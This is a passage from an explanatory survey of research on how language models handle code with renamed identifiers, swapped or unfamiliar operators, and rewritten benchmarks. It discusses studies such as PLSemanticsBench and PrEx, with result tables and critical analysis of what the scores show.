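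The students' average fell only slightly, from 40.5% to 38.7% and 38.0%. The most experienced students improved, from 40.5% with the original names to 55.6% with misleading ones. Le, Nguyen and Nguyen suggest that these students relied more on the structure of the code, but they were a subset of 50 undergraduates, so the rise may be partly due to chance.

A correct answer can also hide a model's reliance on a name. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) gives the example of a Java program that calculates the number of ways to choose two items from three. The function is named `binomialCoefficient`, and the model applied the textbook formula instead of tracing the code. The answer was right, but the model would have given the same answer if the function had contained a bug.

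Misleading names can also affect newer models. *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026) is a case study of Claude Opus 4.6 turning deliberately obscured code back into readable code. The readable version still contained wrong but plausible names. These could mislead later readers, but keeping a bad name does not prove that the model misunderstood what the code does.

### Rewriting benchmarks that models may have seen

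Researchers also rewrite programs to refresh published benchmarks, because models may have seen the originals in training. Guan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Benchmark (Still) Useful?*, automated this for tests in which models predict a program's output or translate code between programming languages. Besides renaming variables, they turned `for` loops into `while` loops, replaced numbers such as `5` with sums such as `7 - 2`, and added conditions that are always true, such as `(8 > 6) or (8 < 6)`. Scores fell by up to 40%.

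In one case, renaming the variable `lists` to `var1` made GPT-4o mini answer with a single number instead of a list, while DeepSeek V3 got both versions right. Other rewrites preserve the result but add a step, such as `7 - 2`, which requires a subtraction that the original didn't. A lower score may come from that extra step.

Other tests are also hard to interpret because their changes may have made the tasks harder. *The Code Barrier* (Nikiema, Samhi and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 250 Java problems and found that they did worse as the code was obscured more heavily, though general-purpose models held up better than specialised coding models. But its methods included encrypting the numbers and text in a program, so the models also had to work out the decryption. *RepoReasoner* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the names and changed the inputs of a project's tests. All seven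 models did worse, with GPT-4.1-Mini falling from 66.6% to 58.8%, but the tool that wrote the new tests was meant to make them more complex.

One way to separate familiarity from difficulty is to rewrite older and newer code in the same way. If the rewriting itself makes code harder, both should suffer. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, did this with bugs in Java programs. Defects4J is an old and widely used collection. The bugs in GitBug-Java date from 2023, close to the end of the tested models' training data, so the models had less opportunity to see them. The researchers replaced names with synonyms and made small structural changes, such as turning `a > b` into `b < a`. These are the average shares of attempts that produced a working repair:

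| Model | Defects4J, original | Defects4J, rewritten | GitBug-Java, original | GitBug-Java, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3% | 72.4% | 68.1% | 68.4% |
| GPT-4o | 65.9% | 61.9% | 50.6% | 52.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 57.2% | 51.4% | 55.3% | 46.7% |

Four other models also did worse on the rewritten Defects4J, and Llama 3.1 fell furthest, from 35.1% to 19.1%. In one extreme case, Claude 3.7 Sonnet repaired a bug in all ten attempts on the original code but in none on the rewritten code. Among the open models, scores fell most on the code that was most predictable to each model. High predictability is a sign that a model is familiar with the code.

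The contrast between the collections is weaker than it looks. None of the changes on GitBug-Java was statistically significant, but the averages cover only 37, 17 and 15 bugs, and GPT-4o-mini's performance fell further there than on Defects4J. De Koning and colleagues also counted only bugs that a model had repaired at least once before the code was rewritten. This selects for lucky successes, so some decline would appear even if the rewriting had no effect, especially for weak models.

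Renaming alone rarely lowered the repair rate. Moving an `else if` into a nested `if` lowered it most consistently, and renaming did harm mainly when combined with structural changes. The new names were synonyms, though, so they kept most of the clues that placeholders remove.

### Whole repositories with new names

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, extended the method to the full projects in SWE-bench Verified, a test built from bugs in open-source Python software. The model works as an agent that searches files, runs commands and edits code. The researchers renamed each project's own files, classes and functions, so that `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. They did not rename Python's keywords and built-ins or anything from outside libraries. Before each of the agent's commands ran, a translator changed the new names back to the old ones.

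The full version of the test also reworded the task description, reordered definitions within files and rewrote code near the fault. The table gives the share of tasks solved:

| Model | Original | New names only | All four changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | not tested | 42.3% |

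Gemini's figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of having leaked into training data, which may explain why its score fell the most. Changing names lowered the other models' scores more than any other single change did. Rewording the task description did not affect the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2.0 points.

The agents also took more actions per task under all four changes, with an increase of 76% for GPT-5.4-mini and 116% for DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Over 80% of the extra actions were for exploring the project rather than editing or testing. In one task from Django, a widely used web framework, an agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones to reach the same repair.

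Misleading names, as well as unfamiliar ones, could be the cause. `LedgerSuite` suggests accounting, so it may confuse an agent looking for database queries. To check whether their changes simply made tasks harder, Chen and colleagues applied them to 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27% of the tasks both with and without the changes, and took only 8% more actions with them.

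The difference in actions is good evidence that familiarity matters. The unchanged success rate is less informative, because 17.27% of 110 is only 19 tasks. If the rate had fallen in the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and a drop that small could easily be masked by random variation.

### Rewrites that make little difference

Some rewrites hardly affect scores even in familiar code. *Automated Logging Is Language-Sensitive* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could add logging statements, which record what a program is doing so that developers can diagnose faults. The model must choose where to put the statement, how serious the event is and what information to record. The researchers collected 744 cases from the histories of real projects in six languages, including Java, Python and C++, and tested seven models,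 including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The researchers then rewrote the surrounding code without changing the correct answer. They added redundant brackets, wrote `1024` in hexadecimal as `0x400`, turned `if ready` into `if (ready) and True`, and removed comments. If the models had depended on remembering the exact text, all their scores should have dropped.

The average changes, on a scale from 0 to 1, ranged from −0.007 for choosing the right place to +0.017 for choosing the right severity, and the 95% confidence interval for every measure included zero. By language, the overall score fell by 0.037 in Python and rose by 0.016 in C++ and 0.010 in Java.

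This null result makes a large average decline unlikely, since the average overall score was 0.309 before the rewriting and the interval for the change runs from −0.019 to +0.006. But Zhong and colleagues did not rename anything, they left the lines most relevant to the answer unchanged, and no rewrite applied to 119 of the 744 cases. Their result is therefore compatible with the declines in the repository study, where new names caused the largest declines.

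Layout also seems to matter little when a model reads code. In *The Hidden Cost of Readability* (2025), removing indentation, spaces and line breaks together cut input tokens by 24.6% with minimal effect on how well models completed code, though removing just one of these sometimes lowered performance. Waheed and colleagues had found that damaging layout and structure did more harm than changing words, but they altered the training code. A model trained on well-formatted code may cope with a badly formatted program, even if training on such programs would have taught it less.

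### What each kind of change can reveal

Identifier renaming works on software of any size. Ordinary tools can still run the code, and the prompt doesn't have to define a new language. Programmers often work with badly named code, so the results have a direct practical use. Because all Python projects share the same `if` and `+`, testing whether a model does better when it recognizes a particular project requires changing the names.

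A drop in a model's score after renaming is harder to interpret when the task depends on the code's purpose, as summarising does, because a good name is evidence of what the code is for. An operator's spelling adds no such evidence once the prompt defines what the operator does.

Most identifier tests also cannot show whether a model can set aside what it has learned about the language, because the model can answer every question correctly using the usual meanings of the keywords and operators. The built-in swap is an exception within ordinary Python, since the program gives `len` and `print` new meanings. Operator swaps test the same ability with symbols that Python does not let a program reassign as freely.

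## Running programs under swapped and new symbols

In *PLSemanticsBench*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the complete rules of a small language, swapped or replaced its operators, and asked the models what happens when a program runs. A revised version, presented in 2026 at the machine-learning conference ICML, covers 492 programs and eleven models, all from 2025 or earlier.

Redefining a plus sign is not purely artificial, since Python lets programmers decide what `+` does between objects of a type they have created. The 2026 paper includes a short program in which `X(10) + X(3)` gives 7 because the type `X` defines `+` as subtraction. The language Scala also lets programmers create new operators, such as `~>`. Anyone reading such code has to look up the operator's definition.

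### The language C\*

C\*, which the 2025 version called IMP, is a small part of C. It has whole-number variables, five arithmetic operators, six comparisons, logical "and", "or" and "not", `if` with `else`, and `while` loops. `break` leaves a loop, `continue` skips to its next round and `halt` ends the program. There are no functions, lists or strings. The loop from the earlier examples looks like this in C\*:

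```
int s;
int i;
i = 1;
while (i <= 4) { s = (s + i); i = (i + 1); };
```

A new variable starts at 0, so the program ends with `s` at 10 and `i` at 5. Setting or reading an undeclared variable stops the program with an error.

The grammar requires brackets around compound expressions such as `(s + i)`. These brackets fix the order of operations, so swapping "and" with "or" causes no precedence problems.

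### Two ways of writing the rules

The researchers wrote the rules of C\* in two established formats. Small-step operational semantics breaks a run into the smallest possible steps and needs 78 rules for C\*. Rule 9 performs an addition:

```
         v3 = v1 + v2
-------------------------------
  < v1 + v2, σ, χ >  →  v3
```

The part above the line is a condition, and the part below is the step it allows. σ stands for the current values of all the variables, and χ for the loops that are running. The rule means that if v3 is the sum of the numbers v1 and v2, then the expression `v1 + v2` turns into v3, whatever the variables hold and whichever loops are running.

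Rule 9 applies only once both sides are numbers. Rule 7 lets the left side take a step towards becoming a number, and Rule 8 does the same for the right side after the left is finished. If `s` holds 6 and `i` holds 4, `(s + i)` becomes 10 as follows:

| Rules | What happens | Expression afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 1 | Work on the left side, look up `s` | `(6 + i)` |
| 8 and 1 | Work on the right side, look up `i` | `(6 + 4)` |
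| 9 | Add | `10` |

A researcher can make `+` subtract by changing only the condition in Rule 9 to `v3 = v1 - v2`. Rules 7 and 8 contain no arithmetic and stay the same.

The other format comes from the K framework, a tool that generates an interpreter from a language's definition. Its rule for addition fits on one line:

```
rule I1 + I2 => I1 +Int I2
```

This replaces the program text `I1 + I2` with the result of `+Int`, K's built-in integer addition. K evaluates both operands automatically, so it needs no equivalent of Rules 7 and 8. The K version covers the language in 36 numbered rules. The researchers used both formats to test whether a model's success depends on how finely the rules divide the computation.

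### The three sets of programs

For the first set, the researchers adapted C++ solutions to programming problems by hand. They turned `for` loops into `while` loops and replaced descriptive names such as `maxIter` with meaningless ones, so the names gave no clues. For the second set, the model Qwen2.5-Instruct 32B translated solutions from Codeforces, a programming-contest site, and the researchers kept those that ran and ended normally.

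A program generator produced the third set at random. Random loops often run forever, so the generator gave each loop a counter and a limit. A typical loop continues while `(condition) && (ble1 <= 5)` holds and ends each round with `ble1 = (ble1 + 2)`. These are the sizes of the three sets, with medians for everything except the number of programs:

| | Hand-written | Translated by a model | Random |
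|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 162 | 165 | 165 |
| Lines | 19 | 106 | 794 |
| Assignments carried out | 9 | 62 | 86 |
| Length of the execution record | 20 | 180 | 190 |
| Deepest nesting of loops in the text | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Deepest nesting reached in the run | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The random programs run for only slightly longer than the translated ones, even though their text is more than seven times as long. Much of that text never runs, and a model has to determine which parts do.

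### What the swap and the new symbols change

Despite its name, KeywordSwap exchanges only operators, such as plus with minus and "and" with "or", and leaves keywords such as `while` unchanged. KeywordObf, where "Obf" stands for obfuscation, replaces both keywords and operators with rare characters, including letters from the extinct Caucasian Albanian alphabet.

The new-symbol renaming changes both the program text and the rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues write in the 2026 paper that under the swap, the programs "remain syntactically identical" and only the rules change. But a caption in the 2025 version describes the programs as transformed too.

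The code page for *PLSemanticsBench* does not show whether the swap changes the program's text. Its sample record for the swap has separate fields for a program and a "mutated" program, but both begin `int ans; ans = 1;`, which contains no operator that the swap would affect. The extra field is not evidence of a change either, because the new-symbol renaming needs it anyway.

The prompt for final values contains a worked example that adds `a` (10) and `b` (23) to get 33, with a blank where the addition operator goes. Under the swap, 33 is correct only if the blank contains a minus sign, so the researchers presumably rewrote the example to match the rules. But the test program goes into the prompt separately, so it could still have its original text.

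The 2026 statement is later and more explicit, and it fits the paper's `2+2` example, so the swap most likely changes only the rules. Swapped programs therefore usually perform a different calculation, which can itself affect accuracy. Some may stop with an error or run forever, and the prompt includes instructions for reporting both.

### Three tasks and two difference scores

The researchers set three tasks. In PredState, the model predicts the final value of every variable. In PredRule, it gets one statement and the current values of the variables, and lists in order the rules that apply. In PredTrace, it writes out a complete run, giving each rule and the values of all the variables after it. In all three tasks, an answer counts as wrong if it contains any mistake or is in the wrong format.

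In one prompt, the statement is `while (n <= 0) { halt; };` and `n` is 100. Under the small-step rules, the answer is the rule list 67, 68, 32, 1, 35, 69. These rules cover, in order, starting the loop, turning to its condition, working on the left side of the comparison, looking up `n`, finding that 100 is not at most 0, and leaving the loop. Under K, the answer is 24, 25, 1, 13, 23, 27.

Two difference scores summarise the results, both in percentage points:

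```
semantic conditioning      = accuracy with the standard rules
                             − accuracy with no rules
semantic shift sensitivity = accuracy with altered rules
                             − accuracy with the standard rules
```

Semantic conditioning measures whether supplying the rules helps with ordinary C\* programs. A positive score does not prove that a model applied all the rules, because a few details could account for the gain. For example, the rules of C\* guarantee that a new variable inside a function starts at 0, which C does not. A model that already scores 100% without the rules can't improve.

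Semantic shift sensitivity measures the effect of the swap or of the new symbols, and a large negative score means a large loss of accuracy. It can make weak models look more robust than they are. When predicting final values under the small-step rules, Qwen2.5 14B fell from 28% to 6% in the swap, and GPT-5-mini fell from 100% to 79%. The losses are similar, at 22 and 21 points, but Qwen2.5 lost most of its correct answers.

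### Checking that models can read the notation

Models could also fail because they cannot read formal rules, so before the main experiments the researchers gave them multiple-choice questions with five options. Models had to choose either the rule that matched an English description or the description that matched a rule. There were 200 questions of each type for the standard rules, the swap and the new symbols.

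The wrong options were chosen to be close to the right one. For a question about Rule 9, they would include Rules 7 and 8, which also concern addition, before any rules for other operators. Most models still scored close to 100% in every version. The exceptions were Qwen2.5 14B and GPT-4o-mini, which scored only about 80% to 90% when matching descriptions to small-step rules. Most of their errors came from confusing neighbouring rules. For instance, whenever the answer was the rule for evaluating the right side of a remainder operation, Qwen2.5 14B chose the rule for computing the remainder.

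This makes it unlikely that most of the models failed because of the notation. But choosing one of five rules is much easier than finding the right one among 78 at every step of a run. Many of the wrong options were also for the same operator as the right one, so a model can tell "evaluate the left side" from "compute the result" without noticing that the result is now a difference instead of a sum.

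### Final values of the hand-written programs

Seven of the models were reasoning models, which their developers trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Three of them, marked R1 below, are Qwen and Llama models that learned from the output of DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of hand-written programs for which each model got every final value right:

| Model | No rules | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols | K: standard | K: swap | K: new symbols |
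|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Qwen 14B | 65 | 58 | 2 | 29 | 81 | 2 | 40 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 84 | 95 | 3 | 77 | 93 | 21 | 72 |
| R1 Llama 70B | 80 | 89 | 2 | 59 | 88 | 2 | 58 |
| QwQ 32B | 93 | 98 | 7 | 86 | 98 | 71 | 82 |
| o3-mini | 94 | 100 | 63 | 95 | 100 | 41 | 84 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 100 | 79 | 99 | 99 | 79 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 |

Every model except Gemini lost far more accuracy with swapped symbols than with new ones. Difficulty reading the symbols can't explain this, because unfamiliar characters should be harder to read than a plus sign. A prior toward the symbols' usual meanings can explain it, because only the swapped symbols have usual meanings that contradict the rules. The different calculations in the swapped programs may also have contributed, but it would be surprising if they lowered QwQ from 98% to 7% and barely affected Gemini.

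Gemini 2.5 Pro followed redefined operators almost perfectly, at least in short programs. The small differences between its columns mean little, because each reasoning model's scores varied across three runs, with a standard deviation usually below 2 points and never above 5.2. Since the best model of 2025 already had almost no difficulty with these programs, the low scores in the table are a poor guide to how models of late 2026 would perform.

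In the swap, QwQ 32B scored 71% with K rules and 7% with small-step rules. The programs and the swap were the same, so QwQ can often set aside the usual meanings, but whether it does depends heavily on how the definitions are written. The layout of the rules may be part of the reason. In K, the altered rule for plus would read `I1 + I2 => I1 -Int I2`, with the old symbol and its new meaning side by side. In the small-step version, the change appears only in the condition of Rule 9, while Rules 7 and 8 also mention `+` and look normal. Layout can't be the whole explanation, because o3-mini did better with the small-step rules.

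Some of the correct answers for new symbols may be guesses, because the worked example in the prompt shows which character assigns a value and which one adds. The run without rules used only the ordinary spelling, so it does not measure how often such guesses would be correct.

### Why chain-of-thought helps except in the swap

The other four models do not reason at length by default. The researchers tested each of them twice, once asking for the answer alone and once asking for chain-of-thought first. These are the percentages correct on the hand-written programs with small-step rules, before and after adding chain-of-thought:

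| Model | Standard | Swap | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28 → 68 | 6 → 4 | 8 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33 → 69 | 4 → 3 | 19 → 33 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25 → 77 | 5 → 2 | 12 → 48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24 → 65 | 6 → 3 | 8 → 27 |

Chain-of-thought lets a model write down each variable's value as it goes instead of working out the whole run at once. This helps a great deal with the standard rules, somewhat less with new symbols, and not at all with swapped ones. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought makes long runs easier for a model to follow but does not overcome what it has learned about operators.

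An example suggests why. Suppose `s` is 10, `i` is 4, and the next line is `s = (s + i)` in a language where `+` subtracts. A model that copies the expression into its working with the values filled in writes `10 + 4`. Its working uses ordinary arithmetic, so it gets 14 instead of 6, and the step looks correct. If the program used `★` for addition, the model would write `10 ★ 4` and would have to check the rules for what `★` means before it could calculate the result.

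Writing out the steps can therefore lead a model more reliably to the wrong answer, because it makes fewer mistakes in the conventional calculation. All four scores in the swap fell, by at most 3 points, or about five programs. With K rules, Qwen2.5 32B's score rose from 4% to 8%.

To avoid the error, a model has to translate every operator before calculating, since a single missed translation can make the final values wrong. The reasoning models had plenty of room to do this in their working. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly succeeded, but the three R1 models did hardly better than the four models above with small-step rules. Long working is therefore not enough unless the model consistently consults the definitions.

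### Longer programs

The researchers ran three of the reasoning models on the translated and random programs. The table again shows the percentage of programs with every final value right:

| Programs and model | No rules | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols | K: standard | K: swap | K: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translated, QwQ 32B | 82 | 82 | 4 | 63 | 83 | 31 | 61 |
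| Translated, GPT-5-mini | 94 | 95 | 65 | 90 | 96 | 76 | 86 |
| Translated, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 | 94 | 87 | 93 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Random, QwQ 32B | 16 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 16 | 0 | 3 |
| Random, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 55 | 17 | 23 | 51 | 14 | 23 |
| Random, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73 | 69 | 39 | 47 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

Gemini's near-perfect results do not carry over to the random programs. New symbols made no difference to its accuracy on the hand-written programs with small-step rules, but lowered it from 69% to 47% on the random ones. The calculation is the same under both spellings, so something about the new symbols must be causing the drop. GPT-5-mini, which lost just 1 point on the hand-written programs, fell from 55% to 23% on the random ones for the same reason.

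Gemini's losses in the swap are harder to interpret because the swap interferes with the counter limit that stops the random loops. Normally, a loop with the condition `(condition) && (ble1 <= 5)` ends once its counter passes 5, because both parts must be true for it to continue. If the text stays the same but `&&` now means "or", the loop continues while either part is true, so passing the limit isn't enough to end it. The counter may also move the wrong way, because `ble1 + 2` now subtracts 2. Some swapped programs could therefore be much harder to follow than the originals, or much easier if a loop never starts.

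Supplying the standard rules did not help with the random programs either. QwQ's score with K rules stayed the same, and the other scores fell by 1 to 6 points. The researchers attribute this to the programs' scale. The rules also lengthen an already long prompt and add little that a model hasn't learned when every symbol has its usual meaning.

The strict marking does not count partial success, which was considerable. With small-step rules and the standard meanings, Gemini got an average of 95% of the variables right in each random program, but got all of them right in only 69% of programs. With new symbols, the figures were 82% and 47%. In one 492-line random program whose run reached the fifth level of nested loops, Gemini predicted every final value correctly.

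QwQ's 7% on the hand-written programs under the swap also looks less extreme by this measure, because it got 38% of the variables right on average. Some of these variables may only be set to a fixed number, so the redefined operators don't affect them. The accuracy figures alone don't show whether QwQ's wrong values were the ones the usual meanings would give. Comparing its answers with the results of the same programs in ordinary C\* would show this.

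### Listing rules and writing full traces

PredRule removes the need to keep track of changing variables. The researchers replaced the body of each loop and each branch with `halt`, so that the model only has to evaluate the condition and find out what happens next. PredTrace requires everything at once. These are the percentages correct with small-step rules, with the standard rules, the swap and the new symbols in that order:

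| Model | Rules for one statement | Full trace |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | 49, 44, 41 | 0, 0, 0 |
| o3-mini | 80, 72, 67 | 5, 3, 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80, 81, 81 | 17, 15, 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94, 96, 98 | 32, 35, 35 |

The swap had much less effect on the lists of rules than on the final values. QwQ lost 5 points on the lists and 91 on the final values. Thimmaiah and colleagues argue that lower scores on the lists show that models rely on the symbols' usual meanings even when there are no changing variables to follow. The results with K rules, where o3-mini fell from 93% to 65%, support this better.

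But the task is also less sensitive to the swap, because the list of rules for an arithmetic expression does not depend on what the operator means. The answer for `(s + i)` is 7, 1, 8, 1, 9 whether Rule 9 adds or subtracts, so a model can answer correctly by matching symbols. An operator's meaning affects the list mainly in conditions. If `<=` meant "at least", `100 <= 0` would be true, so Rule 34 would replace Rule 35 in the earlier example and the run would enter the loop instead of leaving it. A model that lists the right rules under the swap may therefore still calculate with the wrong meaning.

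Most models did worse with small-step rules than with K rules, even under the standard meanings. QwQ listed 92% correctly with K rules and 49% with small-step rules. Models have more chances to go wrong in the small-step format because it has eleven rules for "and", "or" and "not", while K has three.

No model wrote more than 35% of the full traces correctly, and only four wrote any correctly, even though the researchers used only the hand-written programs. A typical program carries out nine assignments, and each can take several rules, so a model must list dozens of steps without leaving one out. The same models predicted almost all the final values correctly under the standard rules, so their low trace scores reflect difficulty reporting every step in the required form more than difficulty following the program.

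Gemini's traces scored 3 points higher with swapped symbols and with new symbols than under the standard rules. Thimmaiah and colleagues present this as a sign of unusual robustness, but 3 points is about five programs, so it is safer to conclude that the altered symbols made no difference. The other models scored too low for a comparison of standard and altered rules to reveal much. Marinov and colleagues responded to this problem with an easier task, in which a model only has to judge whether a program runs successfully or which rule it breaks.

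### Whether rare symbols fail because they take more tokens

The Caucasian Albanian letters could lower accuracy simply because each may take several tokens. To test this, the researchers chose another set of replacement symbols, each of which is a single token for GPT-4o-mini, and ran the hand-written programs again. These are the percentages of programs for which GPT-4o-mini got every final value right:

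| Rules and prompt | Original new symbols | Single-token symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Small-step, answer only | 8.4 | 7.0 |
| Small-step, chain-of-thought | 21.8 | 19.3 |
| K, answer only | 8.2 | 6.2 |
| K, chain-of-thought | 18.1 | 16.9 |

If extra tokens had caused the failures, the single-token symbols should have raised the scores, but all four scores fell slightly. Thimmaiah and colleagues conclude that the new-symbol renaming measures a limit in reasoning from unfamiliar rules, not an effect of the tokenizer.

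That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The researchers tested only one model, and its scores without chain-of-thought were already close to zero. The change from 8.4% to 7.0% is about two programs out of 162. The chain-of-thought scores had more room to change, but their baselines do not match the main results. There, GPT-4o-mini scored 27% with small-step rules and 38% with K rules on what should be the same test, while the K baseline in the rerun is less than half of that 38%. An unexplained 20-point gap between two runs of the same condition makes differences of 1 to 3 points hard to interpret.

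The rerun also controls only for the number of tokens. A symbol can be a single token and still be rare in training, so the model may have a poor embedding for it. The rerun used only the hand-written programs, but extra tokens can add up far more in the random ones, which have a median of 794 lines. New symbols lowered the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini much more on the random programs, so those would be a better place to test the objection. QwQ 32B would also be a better subject than GPT-4o-mini, because it lost 12 to 16 points to new symbols on the hand-written programs and so had room to recover.

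The main results contradict part of the objection. With small-step rules, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 99% and 100% on the hand-written programs despite the rare letters, so at least some models can handle short programs that use them. The objection does not apply to the swap, which uses ordinary operators that are common in training data and still lowered most models' accuracy far more than the rare letters did.

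## Judging whether a renamed program is valid

Marinov and colleagues presented their easier task, Program Executability Prediction (PrEx), at a workshop in October 2026. The model is given a program and the rules of C\* in one of the two formats, and it predicts whether the program runs successfully or stops with an error. If it predicts an error, it also gives the number of the rule that applies. It doesn't have to report any values or write out a run. The researchers wanted to know whether models had failed the earlier tasks because those required long, exact answers or because the models could not reason from the rules at all.

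### Five ways to break a program

The researchers started with the valid programs from the earlier benchmark. They dropped one of the 492 because its prompt, at about 37,000 tokens, was too long for some of the models. A script then made five faulty copies of each program, with one fault per copy. For a program that adds 3045 and 1078, the copies look like this:

| Fault | Change to the program | Small-step rule | K rule |
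|---|---|---|---|
| `break` outside a loop | adds the line `break;` | 73 | 34 |
| `continue` outside a loop | adds the line `continue;` | 76 | 31 |
| Division by zero | `a = 3045;` becomes `a = (3045 / 0);` | 19 | 7 |
| Remainder by zero | adds `ans = 0;` and changes `a = 3045;` to `a = (3045 % ans);` | 23 | 9 |
| Undeclared variable | `ans = (a + b);` becomes `ans = (y + b);` | 2 | 2 |

With the 491 originals, this makes 2,946 programs in six equal classes. Five in six programs fail, so a model that always predicted an error would usually be right about whether a program is valid. But it must also name the rule, so random guessing scores between 16% and 18%.

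The swap exchanges the same operators as before, but in PrEx the program text changes together with the rules, so every renamed program does the same calculation as its original. For example, `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, which the supplied rules define as division by zero. If only the rules changed, `3045 / 0` would mean 3045 times zero, and the faulty program would be valid.

For the new-symbol renaming, Marinov and colleagues replaced the Caucasian Albanian letters with symbols that take one token each, such as `★` for addition and `■` for division, to rule out extra tokens as a cause of errors. But the paper does not name the tokenizer used for this check, and the models come from families with different tokenizers. Also, not all the symbols are new to code. The dollar sign, which stands for multiplication here, marks variables in PHP.

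The nine models are all open, and the largest has 32 billion parameters. Four are versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, and three are versions of Ministral 3. The researchers tested these seven with and without chain-of-thought. The other two are the R1 Qwen models from the previous experiments, which always reason before they answer. The study includes no model as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had followed swapped operators almost perfectly in short programs.

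### Scores on the human-written programs

These are the percentages of correct answers for some of the models on the human-written programs and their faulty copies. An answer counts as correct only if the rule number is right too.

| Model | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swap | Small-step: new symbols | K: standard | K: swap | K: new symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 55 | 35 | 21 | 45 | 22 | 6 |
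| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 92 | 71 | 45 | 70 | 57 | 39 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, chain-of-thought | 97 | 78 | 68 | 99 | 81 | 72 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 87 | 78 | 45 | 90 | 75 | 32 |
| Ministral 3 14B, chain-of-thought | 99 | 78 | 89 | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| R1 Qwen 14B | 92 | 71 | 61 | 91 | 69 | 81 |
| R1 Qwen 32B | 98 | 71 | 88 | 99 | 77 | 98 |

Across all models, prompts and rule formats, the median fall was 19 points with swapped symbols and 32 points with new ones. When models ran programs, by contrast, swapped symbols caused far larger falls than new ones.

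Marinov and colleagues describe new symbols as "consistently harder" on these programs, but some stronger models are exceptions. The swap was harder in six of the 32 comparisons, including both comparisons for R1 Qwen 32B and both for Ministral 3 14B with chain-of-thought.

The two R1 models were tested on both tasks, so their results help show how much of the reversal comes from the task. With small-step rules, the swap lowered R1 Qwen 32B's score by 92 points when it ran programs but by only 27 when it judged them. The loss from new symbols fell from 18 points to 10, so the swap was still more harmful. For R1 Qwen 14B, new symbols became more harmful than the swap with small-step rules, but not with K rules. Judging programs instead of running them therefore made the swap much less harmful for both models, but the reversed medians also depend on the other models in the study, many of which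 are small or answered without chain-of-thought and did poorly with new symbols.

### Why the swap can cost only so much

Among the faults in PrEx, only division by zero depends directly on a symbol that the swap changes. The words `break` and `continue` keep their spelling, the remainder sign `%` keeps its meaning, and an undeclared variable is undeclared whatever the operators mean. A model that ignored the new definitions would treat `3045 * 0` as multiplication and classify the program as valid. If it made no other mistakes, it would still get five of the six classes right and score about 83%.

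Marinov and colleagues do not give this figure, but it follows from their design, and their results largely fit it. The three strongest models scored between 71% and 81% under the swap on the human-written programs. Across all three sets of programs, no model scored above 81% under the swap in any of the 96 published results. With new symbols, however, R1 Qwen 32B reached 98%.

The sizes of the losses also fit this explanation. Missing every division by zero would lower a score by up to 16.7 points. Seven of the tested setups scored at least 89% with the standard rules in both formats, and they lost between 14 and 27 points under the swap. Their losses to new symbols varied much more, from 1 to 40 points. One would expect this pattern if the swap made all seven fail on roughly the same programs, while new symbols tested how well each could use unfamiliar definitions.

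Chain-of-thought also helped more under new symbols than under the swap. With K rules, it raised Ministral 3 14B from 32% to 91% under new symbols, but only from 75% to 79% under the swap. With small-step rules, the model rose from 45% to 89% under new symbols and did not change under the swap. Even careful reasoning will miss the division by zero if it uses the ordinary meaning of `*`.

The researchers also broke the scores down by type of fault. Accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap, which they take as a sign of bias toward the usual meaning of division. Their chart of this breakdown gives no exact figures, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show how much of the loss came from division by zero.

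Some of the loss must come from elsewhere. When R1 Qwen 32B fell by 27 points with small-step rules, division by zero could account for at most 16.7 of them. The other 10 points or so correspond to about 100 of the 972 programs in this test. One possible reason is that the usual meanings of the operators can change which lines seem to run. Marinov and colleagues use a program that finds a whole-number square root, with `i` starting at 1 and `n` at 10. Its loop begins like this:

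```
while ((i * i) <= n) {
```

The swapped version would be:

```
while ((i / i) >= n) {
```

The loop runs as before under the supplied rules. With the symbols' usual meanings, its condition would be true only if 1 were at least 10, so the loop would never start. A model that read the program that way could miss any fault inside the loop, even one that involves no swapped symbol. It could also find faults that don't exist. If `i` started at 0, the usual reading of `i / i` would be a division by zero, although the program multiplies 0 by 0.

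These errors would explain why models score below 83%, but the published results do not show how often they happen. A score of 79% also does not prove that a model ignored the swap, because the model could have followed it and made mistakes in other classes. Scoring the division class separately would give a clearer test, because a model that consistently used the ordinary meanings would get almost none of those programs right, while one that followed the rules could get all of them.

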